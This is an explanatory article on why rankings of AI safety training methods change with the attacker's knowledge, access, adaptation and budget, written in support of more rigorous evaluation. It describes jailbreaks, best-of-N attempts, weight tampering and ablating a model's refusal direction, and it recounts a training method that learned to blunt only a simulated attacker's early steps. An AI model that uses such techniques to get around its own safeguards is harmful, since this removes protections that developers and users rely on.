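# How rankings of AI safety training methods change with what the attacker knows

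## Safety training methods, attackers and rankings

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of writing, after which it will continue from a harmful request much as it would from a harmless one. Developers therefore train it further, so that it refuses harmful requests or lacks the knowledge needed to fulfil them. The several ways of doing this are called safety training methods.

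People also look for ways around the training. An attack is an attempt to get the model to do what its developer trained it not to do, and a jailbreak is an attack that works through the wording of a request. Researchers who propose a new safety training method usually test it and older methods against a set of attacks, then publish a table of how often each attack succeeded, with the method that has the lowest success rates ranked first. That ranking holds for the attackers in the test, but it can change if an attacker designs new attacks for each method instead of reusing old ones.

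### How the training methods work

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which changes them. The lists between the layers are the model's internal activations (papers also call them latents, hidden states or representations). The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer changes the lists. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the output is from what the developer wanted.

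Most developers start with supervised safety fine-tuning, which Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, call the predominant approach. The developer pairs harmful requests with refusals, mixes them with ordinary questions and good answers, and trains the model to imitate the answer in every pair. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the loss as a weighted sum:

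$$\alpha \cdot (\text{error on refusing harmful requests}) + (1-\alpha) \cdot (\text{error on answering harmless ones})$$

A larger α puts more weight on safety and may reduce utility somewhat, meaning how well the model still does ordinary, harmless tasks. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts after training on pairs of which only about 5% were refusals. However, nobody had reworked those prompts to get past the training.

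Adversarial training attacks the model during training. At each step, software searches for a change to the request that would make the model comply, then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses the changed request too. This is slow with text, because words can't be changed by small amounts and the search has to swap whole tokens. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, put the computation for one such text attack at hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. They searched over the tokens' embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers, so software can shift it slightly in whichever direction makes a harmful answer more likely, up to a fixed maximum distance per token. Their loss then makes a safe answer to the altered request more likely and a specific harmful answer less likely, while a further term keeps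 ordinary answers good. Training this way took 299 times less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that searches for text attacks.

Users can't type disturbed embeddings, so it isn't obvious why training on them should help against typed attacks. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a partial explanation. For a simplified linear model that learns regression tasks from examples in its prompt, they proved an upper bound on the error under attacks on the input. The bound falls as the disturbances allowed in training grow. This connects training on disturbed embeddings with protection against input attacks, although a linear model is much simpler than a chatbot. Developers can also train on both disturbed embeddings and text attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language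 Models* (2026) describes a successor method, MixAT, that adds some text attacks back into training at a similar running time.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the disturbance deeper. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into two parts: early layers *f*, which turn a request *x* into activations, and later layers *g*, which turn activations into an output. With *y* for the desired answer, *L* for the loss and θ for the weights of both parts, ordinary adversarial training solves

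$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i + \delta_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

and LAT solves

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The disturbance δ enters before *f* in the first line and after it in the second, which is the only difference between them. The inner "max" searches for the most damaging disturbance of size at most ε. The outer "min" holds that disturbance fixed and adjusts the weights so that the model gives the desired answer despite it. In this original, untargeted form, the disturbance pushes the model away from good answers in general. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced a targeted form, in which the disturbance pushes the model toward a particular harmful answer. They disturbed four layers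 spread evenly through the network, with a separate limit on the size of the disturbance in each.

LAT simulates an attack on the model's activations as a training technique. Casper and colleagues state that the threat they have in mind is not someone with access to the activations. They hypothesize that activations encode concepts more compactly than text does, so failures that are hard to trigger with text may be easier to find and train away by attacking the activations. Whether a LAT model also withstands a real attacker with access to its activations is a separate question.

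Circuit breakers, also called representation rerouting (RR), change the activations that produce an answer rather than training the model to choose a different one. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) keep a frozen copy of the original model beside the one in training and use two sets of examples. The first set contains harmful text. Its loss is the cosine similarity between the two models' activations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training lowers it to 0 and no further. The second set contains harmless conversations and some refusals. Its loss is the distance between the two models' activations, so training keeps them close. Only the first loss counts at the start, and weight shifts toward the second as training goes on. If all goes well, a model that begins a harmful answer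 becomes incoherent partway through. Zou and colleagues argue that this should work against any attack, since the activations that produce a harmful answer don't depend on how the attack elicited it.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests still has the knowledge it withholds. Unlearning is training meant to remove that knowledge, so that even a successful jailbreak extracts little of it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an unlearning method now usually called RMU, along with a test of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, chosen as stand-ins for hazardous knowledge. RMU pushes the model's activations on hazardous text along a fixed direction unrelated to the content, and keeps its activations on harmless text near their original values. Circuit breakers work in a similar way, and Zou and colleagues present them as an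 extension of RMU.

All of these methods leave open-weight models vulnerable, because anyone can download the weights and train the model again. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents TAR, a method that simulates this attack during training. TAR starts from a model that already has a safeguard. In each round, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the current model, and TAR measures how much of the safeguard survived. It then adjusts the weights from before the attack so that such attacks achieve less. A second loss term preserves the model's utility. When TAR was set to raise the simulated attacker's loss, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of fine-tuning, after which the attacker recovered. A different loss, which makes the model's predictions on hazardous text as uncertain as possible, eventually produced resistance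 throughout the simulated attack.

Developers often combine these methods. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tests RMU with and without LAT added, and uses representation rerouting as an unlearning method. A ranking entry with a method's name therefore represents one particular trained model, with its own starting point, data and add-ons.

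### How a test counts success

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets the model to comply. If an attack succeeds on 30 of 200 requests, the rate is 15%. Deciding what counts as success is the difficult part.

Most papers use an automated judge instead of human readers to assess answers. The judge is usually a second language model with a written rubric, or a smaller model trained for the purpose. It receives the request and the answer and returns a verdict. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), defines the judge as a yes-or-no function that compares the answer with the original harmful request rather than the attacker's reworded prompt, because the rewording may hide what the attacker wanted.

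Other judges grade answers on a scale. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses StrongREJECT as its main measure of harm, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5 and counts an answer as harmful from 3 upward. The choice of cutoff can change the success rate substantially. If four answers score 2, 3, 3 and 5, the success rate is 75% with a cutoff of 3 and 25% with a cutoff of 4.

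Judges also make mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues checked some of their own results by hand and estimated that in some cases a majority of the "successful" attacks may have been false alarms. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring this error as the gap between the success rate according to the judge and the rate according to human readers. Even a large gap leaves a ranking unchanged if it is the same for every method. But models trained with different safety methods respond to attacks differently, some with a polite refusal and some with garbled text, and a judge that misreads one kind of response more than another can change the ranking even when the attacker stays the same.

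The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. Developers want it to be high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones, where excessive refusal is called overrefusal. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a mid-sized model refused 17.5% of prompts that look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful. Refusals are easier to recognize than harm, and the same paper uses one classifier for refusals but three judges together for harmfulness. The refusal rate and the attack success rate needn't add up to 100%, because some responses neither refuse nor comply, such as gibberish from a circuit-broken model.

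Success rates also need to be reported with a measure of utility. Xu and colleagues point out that a trivial defense that always gives safe-looking but uninformative answers would score as robust. Most papers guard against this with standard exams such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, but these exams can miss a loss of usefulness. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that earlier evaluations had used the usual chat format for the safety questions but not for the utility questions. When the chat format was used for both, R2D2 often refused harmless requests.

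Unlearning aims to remove knowledge, so it needs a different measure. Researchers give the model the hazardous-knowledge exam and look for accuracy near 25%, which is what guessing yields with four choices. Che and colleagues combine this accuracy with general ability in one score. They subtract the drop in general ability from the drop in hazardous knowledge, then divide the result by the drop in hazardous knowledge that would bring accuracy down to guessing. A score of 1 means complete removal with no loss of general ability. An accuracy of 35% on the exam isn't comparable to an attack success rate of 35%, so a fair ranking lists unlearned models and refusing models separately or tests both on the same task.

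### What an attacker knows, touches, adapts and spends

Papers tend to describe an attacker with a single word, such as "black-box" or "strong", which can conflate four properties that vary separately.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge, based on what the attacker can see. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the text that the model returns. At the middle level, the attacker also sees output scores, which are the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. At the highest level, called white-box, the attacker sees the weights and activations and can compute how any small change would affect the output. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the output scores or the type of defense, but not the weights.

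Touch is what the attacker can change. Most attackers can change only the prompt, but a tampering attack, as Che and colleagues define it, changes the model's weights or internal activations. Knowledge and touch often go together, but not always. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an online service, so those customers change weights they can't see. The white-box attackers in the survey by Xu and colleagues can see the whole model but change only the prompt, because the survey excludes fine-tuning.

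Adaptation means designing or tuning an attack against the particular defense under test. A static attack instead comes from a fixed list. The attacker's budget is how many attempts and how much computing power, money or expert time they can use. Repetition alone raises the chance of success. If an attack works one time in ten and each try is independent, ten tries succeed at least once about 65% of the time.

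Four common kinds of attack look like this:

| Attack | Everyday example | Sees | Can change | Adapts to this defense? | Typical budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred | Someone pastes in a prompt from a forum because it worked on another company's chatbot | Nothing about this model | The prompt | No | A minute |
| Gray-box | A developer pays for a service that returns output scores and rewords the request after each reply | Output scores, perhaps the type of defense | The prompt | Often | Usage fees, some days |
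| White-box | A student downloads an open model and has a computer search for wordings that bring it closer to complying | Weights and activations | The prompt | Only if the search takes the defense into account | Hours on a graphics card |
| Tampering | A hobbyist downloads the same model and trains the refusals out of it | Usually the weights | Weights or activations | Sometimes | Hours on a graphics card |

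An attacker can adapt without white-box access. Someone who sees only the text in a chat window can read a refusal, guess what triggered it and try something else. Nasr and colleagues used human attackers like this alongside automated searches that don't need the model's weights. They generally recommend attacks that work directly on text, because they found gradient-based methods still unreliable.

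That unreliability is one reason a white-box attack need not be strong. The label only describes what the attacker can access. An evaluator with full access to the weights can still run an off-the-shelf attack, designed for a different defense, for a few minutes and report a low success rate. Nasr and colleagues complain that much of the literature does roughly this, applying generic attack algorithms from earlier work unchanged. Tampering can also be accidental. Hossain and colleagues include the case of a developer who weakens a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose.

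Researchers disagree about how much computation to allow the attacker. Nasr and colleagues allow a large amount because they think a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day offers no real security. Tamirisa and colleagues set a lower limit, for instance 500 steps of fine-tuning, because an attacker with the resources for a large part of the original training would simply build an unprotected model. Hossain and colleagues allow 40 trial configurations for each pairing of attack and model. They count only those that lower the model's score on a general exam by no more than a tenth, since a badly damaged model is of little use to an attacker even if it complies with every request. All three positions are defensible, and each could rank a different training method first.

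A developer would most like to know the worst-case success rate, the highest rate that any attacker within the stated limits could reach. Testing a finite set of attacks can't measure it. Che and colleagues note that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so a search through prompts can only give a lower bound. If the measured rate is 5%, the worst case is at least about 5% but could be far higher.

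### Reversal and collapse

Suppose a laboratory tests two safety training methods on 200 harmful requests, with the same judge and similar utility. These attack success rates are invented:

| Attacker | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred attacks from earlier papers | 5% | 20% |
| Gray-box attacker who adapts to each method | 45% | 25% |
| White-box attacker who adapts, with a large budget | 96% | 95% |

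A is clearly better against transferred attacks, but B is better against the gray-box attacker. This is a ranking reversal, in which one method beats another under one attacker and loses to it under a different one. It could happen if A's training had mostly taught the model to spot the old attacks. Anyone who tested only transferred attacks would choose A, which would be the wrong choice if the real attackers adapt.

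The last row shows a ranking collapse, in which the attacker defeats both methods about equally and neither ranks above the other. The one-point gap is noise, since with 200 requests per method, chance alone would fairly often produce a difference of about two points. The earlier rows remain true after a collapse. If the only people who will ever attack a model are those who paste in old prompts, A is the safer choice, but how long that will stay true is an open question. A tie is not a collapse when the attack is so weak that it fails on both models, because the test then provides no evidence about their order.

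The way a paper combines results for several attackers into one figure can hide all of this. Averaged over the first two rows, A scores 25% and B 22.5%, nearly a tie. Taking only each method's worse row, A scores 45% and B 25%. Hossain and colleagues report both the worst case across all their attacks and the average across the malicious ones.

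## Why the order of methods can change with the attacker

### How a test can put the weaker method first

No evaluator can try every attack, so a measured attack success rate is only a lower bound on the worst case, apart from judging errors and chance in which requests the test includes. If the gap between the measured rate and the worst case is larger for one training method than for another, the test can rank them in the wrong order.

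Let $a^*$ and $b^*$ be the true worst-case success rates against methods A and B, and let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the amounts by which the test falls short of them. The test then reports

$$a = a^* - e_A, \qquad b = b^* - e_B, \qquad e_A, e_B \ge 0.$$

Suppose A is really the weaker method, so that $a^* > b^*$. The test puts A first whenever $a < b$, and substituting the two expressions gives

$$e_A - e_B > a^* - b^*.$$

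The test ranks A and B in the wrong order when it underestimates A's worst-case failure rate by more than B's, and the gap between those errors is larger than the true difference between the methods. For example, suppose the worst-case failure rate is 90% for A and 70% for B, and the test underestimates A's by 80 points and B's by 40. The measured rates are then 10% and 30%, so A looks three times as safe as B.

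A weak test can still rank methods correctly if its shortfall is the same for every method, however large. A stronger attack can also make a ranking worse. If the evaluator in this example found a better attack that worked only on B and raised B's measured rate to 60%, the comparison would be more misleading even though the figure for B would be more accurate.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the shortfall a model's obscurity to an attack. Nobody can compute it exactly, because that would require knowing the worst case. But they argue that an evaluator can often guess in advance whether the shortfall is large by asking whether the attack would find any weaknesses the model had.

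### Why the shortfall differs between methods

Much of the answer comes from research on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has changed so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier gets the class wrong. A white-box attacker usually finds one by following the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in that direction, computes the gradient again and repeats.

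A defense can make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) calls this gradient masking. An attacker who follows the gradient to find these examples makes no progress if the loss is flat or jagged around the starting input.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published classifier on which a standard attack achieved little because the final scores were so large that the gradient rounded to zero for almost every pixel. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of the classifier's decisions, and gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

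*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three other causes of masking and presents a way around each: operations that have no usable gradient, randomness added while the classifier runs, and very long computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. An evaluator who doesn't use the matching workaround will fall far short of the strongest possible attack on a defense that masks gradients, and much less short on one that doesn't.

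Training can also produce masking that nobody designed. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, studied adversarial training in which the simulated attacker takes only one gradient step per picture, which takes little compute. The training loss is low if the classifier has become robust, but also if it has changed so that one step no longer leads to a damaging picture. The second is what happened. The average cosine similarity between the change chosen by a single step and the change found by a longer search was 0.13 in an ordinary classifier and 0.02 after this training. Tramèr and colleagues stress that the classifier had weakened the training attack rather than merely memorized it, to the point that even undefended classifiers could easily handle the pictures the attack produced. Their remedy was to add attacks made against other, fixed models, because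 the classifier in training can't influence how strong those attacks are.

Tamirisa and colleagues saw something similar in a language model when an early version of TAR learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the simulated fine-tuning. This kind of failure is why *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) warns that it is dangerous to test a defense only with the attack used to train it, even if that attack was the strongest one known, because the defense is now tuned to it.

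Methods may also differ in how the model's refusals work. Safety training could concentrate the signal that triggers a refusal in a few directions, meaning a few fixed patterns within the activations. An attacker who can change the activations, and who has measured those directions in the model under attack, could then cancel most of the refusal at once. Directions taken from a different model might not work. A test that used them would therefore greatly underestimate this attacker on such a model, and probably underestimate it less on a model whose refusals depend on many directions. Abbas and colleagues investigated this for LAT. The difference matters for a ranking only if the stated limits let the attacker change the activations, because someone who can only write prompts can't change them directly.

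### More attempts with the same attack

The order can also change when the attack stays the same and only the number of attempts grows. Imagine that under method A, 10% of harmful requests succeed with a chance of 0.5 on each attempt, and the other 90% never succeed. Under method B, every request succeeds with a chance of 0.02 on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the expected success rates after *N* of them are

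$$A(N) = 0.1\,(1 - 0.5^N), \qquad B(N) = 1 - 0.98^N.$$

| Attempts per request | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 9.6% |
| 6 | 9.8% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 18.3% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 86.7% |

The curves cross between the fifth and sixth attempts. A test with one attempt measures only the average chance of success, which is lower for B. With many attempts, the result depends more on how many requests can succeed at all than on that average.

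The earlier inequality gives the same answer. With unlimited attempts, the worst case is 10% for A and 100% for B, so a one-attempt test falls short by 5 points on A and 98 on B. The shortfalls differ by 93 points, more than the 90 points between the worst cases, so the test ranks B first. Whether that order is a mistake depends on how many attempts the real attacker gets. If a service locks people out after three attempts and they can't easily open new accounts, B is the better choice. If anyone can download the model and query it without limit, A is better.

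Attack success rates on real models do rise steeply with more attempts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made up to 10,000 varied attempts at each of 159 harmful requests on leading models of the time, and reviewed the apparent successes by hand. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asking once in plain words succeeded for 0.6% of requests, compared with 41% for 100 varied attempts and 78% for 10,000. Some of the increase came from varying the requests rather than from the number of attempts, and the effect of variation differed greatly between models. With 500 varied attempts, the success rate was 56% on GPT-4o and 24% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Hughes and colleagues report that these rates were 22 times and 3.5 times those from 500 plain repetitions, which implies rates of about 2.5% and 7% for plain repetition. GPT-4o was therefore safer than Gemini 1.5 Pro against plain repetition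 but much weaker against varied attempts. These are whole commercial models rather than training methods, but this is the same kind of reversal.

Crossing isn't automatic, though. Hughes and colleagues found that success on many models roughly follows the curve

$$-\log(\text{success rate}) = a N^{-b},$$

where *a* sets the starting level and *b* the speed at which success grows. (This *a* has nothing to do with method A.) They found similar values of *b* for many of the models. Two models with exactly the same *b* never change places, because the one with the larger *a* has the lower success rate at every *N*.

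Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that the growth of risk varied more across models. Some models that looked robust in a standard test deteriorated quickly under many parallel attempts. They give each request its own chance of success, drawn from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. From 100 samples they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler estimate. Both formulas imply that every request succeeds eventually, so neither could describe method A at very large *N*. This may hardly matter when forecasting from 100 attempts to 1,000, but it makes the formulas poor evidence about the worst case.

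### What happened with image classifiers

Between 2017 and 2020, several groups re-tested published defenses for image classifiers, and the results repeatedly changed the order. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors, which try to flag altered pictures rather than classify them correctly. They considered three attackers: one unaware of the detector, one who knew how it had been trained but not its parameters, and one who knew everything. One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits made by the unaware attacker. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the protected classifier directly, they succeeded every time and had to alter the pictures only about 10% more than without the defense. Against the fully informed attacker, little difference remained between the detectors. Five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little,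 and two helped only on simple pictures.

Uesato and colleagues recorded a reversal the following year. They measured robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color pictures in ten classes, a defense named PixelDefend kept 75% against a transferred attack, the strongest in its original evaluation. Adversarial training kept only 47% against a white-box attacker. When Uesato and colleagues used a search that needs no gradients, PixelDefend fell to about 10%, while adversarial training didn't fall below 47%. Another defense, which cleans up a picture before classifying it, had won a public competition against more than 100 attacks by people who didn't know the defense. On a set of larger photographs, it kept 75% against attacks generated using the undefended classifier, but fell to 0% when Uesato and colleagues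 attacked the cleaning step and the classifier as a single system.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from one conference, all presented as able to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients, and tailored attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. Adversarial training was again among the defenses that withstood the attacks.

Almost no developers of defenses tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but by 2020 nearly all did. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen recent defenses and got past every one. A common fault in the original evaluations was reusing an attack tailored to an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools. Many papers had also combined their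 own idea with adversarial training and presented the combination as stronger than either part, but Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

Croce and Hein made the clearest before-and-after comparison. Their AutoAttack runs four different attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as lost if any one of them succeeds. They applied it to 49 classifiers without randomness. In all but one case it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper, and in 13 cases the difference was more than 10 points. Their main CIFAR-10 comparison has 25 classifiers, four of which show what happened to the order:

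| Classifier | Robust accuracy in its own paper | Place | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reported score | 68.7% | 1 | 36.45% | 17 |
| Second-highest reported score | 66.9% | 2 | 26.93% | 22 |
| Adversarial training with additional data | 62.5% | 3 | 59.53% | 1 |
| Standard adversarial training | 47.04% | 17 | 44.04% | 10 |

The original papers ran their own tests, some on only part of the pictures, so the accuracies in the reported column are not directly comparable. They still illustrate the inequality from the start of the section. The original tests overstated the top classifier's accuracy by at least 32 points and that of standard adversarial training by at least 3. The 29-point difference between these overstatements was far larger than adversarial training's actual lead of 8 points.

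Even within this one evaluation, a single attack could give a badly misleading result. Against one classifier, the first of the four attacks left an accuracy of 89%, while another reduced it to zero. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum for any new defense. At almost the same time, Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have sufficed for the thirteen defenses they examined. These positions are compatible because a fixed set of varied attacks exposes gross overstatements of robustness with little effort, but its success rate is only a lower bound on what a tailored attack could achieve.

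Better attacks eventually revealed a real difference between image defenses that the original figures had hidden. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) reports that only adversarial training and its variants had held up over time. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but with serious limits: it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, and doesn't protect against kinds of alteration not used in training.

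### When a borrowed attack beats a direct one

A white-box attacker can do whatever a less informed attacker can, including reusing somebody else's attack, so the best white-box attack must succeed at least as often as the best transferred one. If a paper reports that transferred attacks succeed more often, its white-box search is failing for some reason other than the model's robustness. Readers can check published results for this sign that the search fell far short of the best possible attack, without running any experiments.

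The 2017 experiment by Tramèr and colleagues is an example. On their ordinary classifier, a white-box attack caused errors on 69.6% of pictures and attacks transferred from other models caused errors on at most 43.8%, which is the normal order. After low-compute adversarial training, the white-box attack caused errors on 26.6%, while attacks transferred from four other models caused errors on 35.2% to 36.3%. The white-box error rate was at least 9.7 points below the worst case, so anyone who looked only at that rate would have thought the training worked much better than it did.

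Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing weaker and stronger attacks on each picture separately, because an average can hide cases in which only the weaker attack succeeds. They suggest a similar check with gradient-free searches, which should almost always do worse than gradient-based ones. Adversarial training with a stronger simulated attacker passes this second check, because Uesato and colleagues found that only 0.2% of pictures resisted the gradient-based search but not the gradient-free one.

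Passing such checks is only weak evidence that a defense does not mask gradients. Athalye and colleagues listed five typical signs of masking and cautioned that they might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers still came to treat the list as a sufficient test, and that some defenses mask gradients without showing the signs. A transferred attack that beats a white-box attack is good evidence that the white-box figure is too low, but if the white-box attack does better, as expected, both attacks may still have been poor.

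### Why language models are harder to test

The shortfalls are probably larger for language models, and harder to estimate. Nasr and colleagues recount that in image research, algorithms that needed little computation broke defenses far more reliably than people could. No equally good search method exists for text. One widely used search takes about a quarter of a million queries to produce a single short piece of text, and expert humans working by trial and error routinely do better. Nasr and colleagues got automated searches to work well, some of them driven by other language models, but only after scaling them up and tuning them to each defense. The result therefore depends on how much effort evaluators put into attacking each defense, and they rarely put in the same amount.

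*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the worst case is harder to define for language models than for image models. Image researchers agreed on narrow limits, such as changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. An attacker on a language model can usually write anything, and can sometimes retrain the model. With limits this loose, the worst case could be close to 100% for every method that leaves the harmful knowledge in place. The true difference $a^* - b^*$ between two such methods would then be close to zero, and almost any difference between their shortfalls would decide the measured order. A ranking under such limits might reflect which methods are hard to attack with current tools more than which are robust.

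Image researchers can sometimes also use a mathematical proof to limit how far an attack could fall short of the best possible one. Croce and Hein tested a classifier of handwritten digits whose developers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so a perfect attack could lower it by at most another 0.64 points. According to Rando and colleagues, none of the usual defenses for language models allows this kind of formal analysis.

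The success count is less reliable too, because a judge has to decide whether a text is harmful, whereas an image classifier's answer is either right or wrong. If the judge counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a success, the measured rate can exceed the true worst case, so it is no longer a lower bound. Rando and colleagues also describe an error in the other direction, where a defense could filter its answers with the evaluator's own judge and score perfectly, even if the judge overlooks harmful text. Companies also update their hosted models without notice, so two evaluators who test the same product a month apart may be testing different models.

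Not everyone sees this as a step backward. Rando and colleagues discuss the view that the work has become messier because it now deals with real security problems instead of toy ones. Another view is that jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than adversarial images, because a model only has to avoid certain behavior in every context, while a classifier must still be able to give every label in the right context. That may make a robust method easier to build, but it doesn't help an evaluator tell whether a method is robust. A third view is that a layered system that stops most attacks could be secure enough without any guarantee. For a developer who needs only that, the success rate of likely attackers matters more than the worst case, and the evaluator must find out who those attackers are and what resources they have.

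## Experiments with borrowed attacks and attacks made for each model

An attacker can make an attack for the target model or borrow one made for another model. Running both kinds on every model in a comparison shows whether the ranking depends on where the attack came from. Abbas and colleagues did this for three safety training methods in April 2025.

### Three versions of one model

Abbas and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023. One version was Meta's chat model, which has standard supervised safety fine-tuning. They trained two others from it, one with adversarial training on perturbed embeddings and one with LAT.

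The attack changes the model's activations and leaves the prompt alone, so it is a tampering attack. Earlier research had found that a chat model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its activations. An attacker who controls the running model can use little computing power to estimate this direction and remove it while the model answers.

The attacker can also use a direction measured in a different model. Abbas and colleagues varied which model the direction came from. They gave each version 520 harmful requests, 420 from a public collection and 100 written by GPT-4. The table gives the share of requests that each version still refused (higher is safer), with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

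| Version | Its own direction | Standard version's direction | LAT version's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 20.38% (16.91–23.85) | 20.38% (its own) | 10.77% (8.10–13.44) |
| Adversarial training | 38.08% (33.91–42.25) | 24.04% (20.37–27.71) | 13.65% (10.71–16.59) |
| LAT | 16.92% (13.71–20.13) | 25.77% (22.03–29.51) | 16.92% (its own) |

When the attack on each version uses that version's own direction, adversarial training ranks first by a wide margin and LAT ranks last. When every attack uses the standard version's direction, LAT ranks first and adversarial training second. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT may make a model safer against known attacks but more vulnerable to attacks tailored to it.

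However, the tailored attack wasn't always the strongest. The adversarially trained version refused 38.08% of requests under its own direction but only 13.65% under LAT's. Anyone able to apply the first direction could apply the second, so the test with its own direction understated the damage by at least 24.4 points. For the standard version, the test understated it by at least 9.6 points. In image research, a borrowed attack that beats one made for the model is a known warning sign. For LAT, its own direction was the stronger of the two tested.

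This is also a real example of the inequality for misleading tests. If we take the strongest attack tested as the worst case, adversarial training is 3.3 points weaker than LAT. But the test that attacked each version with its own direction fell 24.4 points short of that worst case for adversarial training and matched it for LAT, so it put adversarial training 21.2 points ahead.

When each version is judged by its lowest refusal rate, LAT again ranks first at 16.92%, followed by adversarial training at 13.65% and standard fine-tuning at 10.77%. This comparison is slightly unfair to adversarial training, which was tested against three directions, while the other two versions were tested against two each. Nobody tried the direction from the adversarially trained model on the other two. It was the weakest of the three on its own model, so my guess is that it would probably have had little effect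 on the others.

Some of these gaps are small enough to be chance. If two refusal rates have standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$, the 95% margin on their difference is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}.$$

Applying this to the published standard errors gives the following differences, in percentage points:

| Difference in refusal rate | Own directions | Standard version's direction | LAT version's direction |
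|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training minus LAT | +21.2 (±5.3) | −1.7 (±5.2) | −3.3 (±4.4) |
| Standard minus LAT | +3.5 (±4.7) | −5.4 (±5.1) | −6.2 (±4.2) |
| Adversarial training minus standard | +17.7 (±5.4) | +3.7 (±5.0) | +2.9 (±4.0) |

Two pairs of methods change places depending on the attack, but only one method in each pair ever has a clear lead. Adversarial training clearly beats LAT in the first column, where each model faces its own direction, but LAT's leads in the other two columns could be due to chance. LAT beats standard fine-tuning in those two columns, though only barely in one, and standard fine-tuning's lead in the first column could be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't firmly establish a ranking reversal, but it does show that adversarial training's advantage over LAT depends on the attack, because the gap between them changed by 22.9 points from the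 first column to the second, with a margin of error of about 7.4. Among the lowest rates, only LAT's lead over standard fine-tuning is clear.

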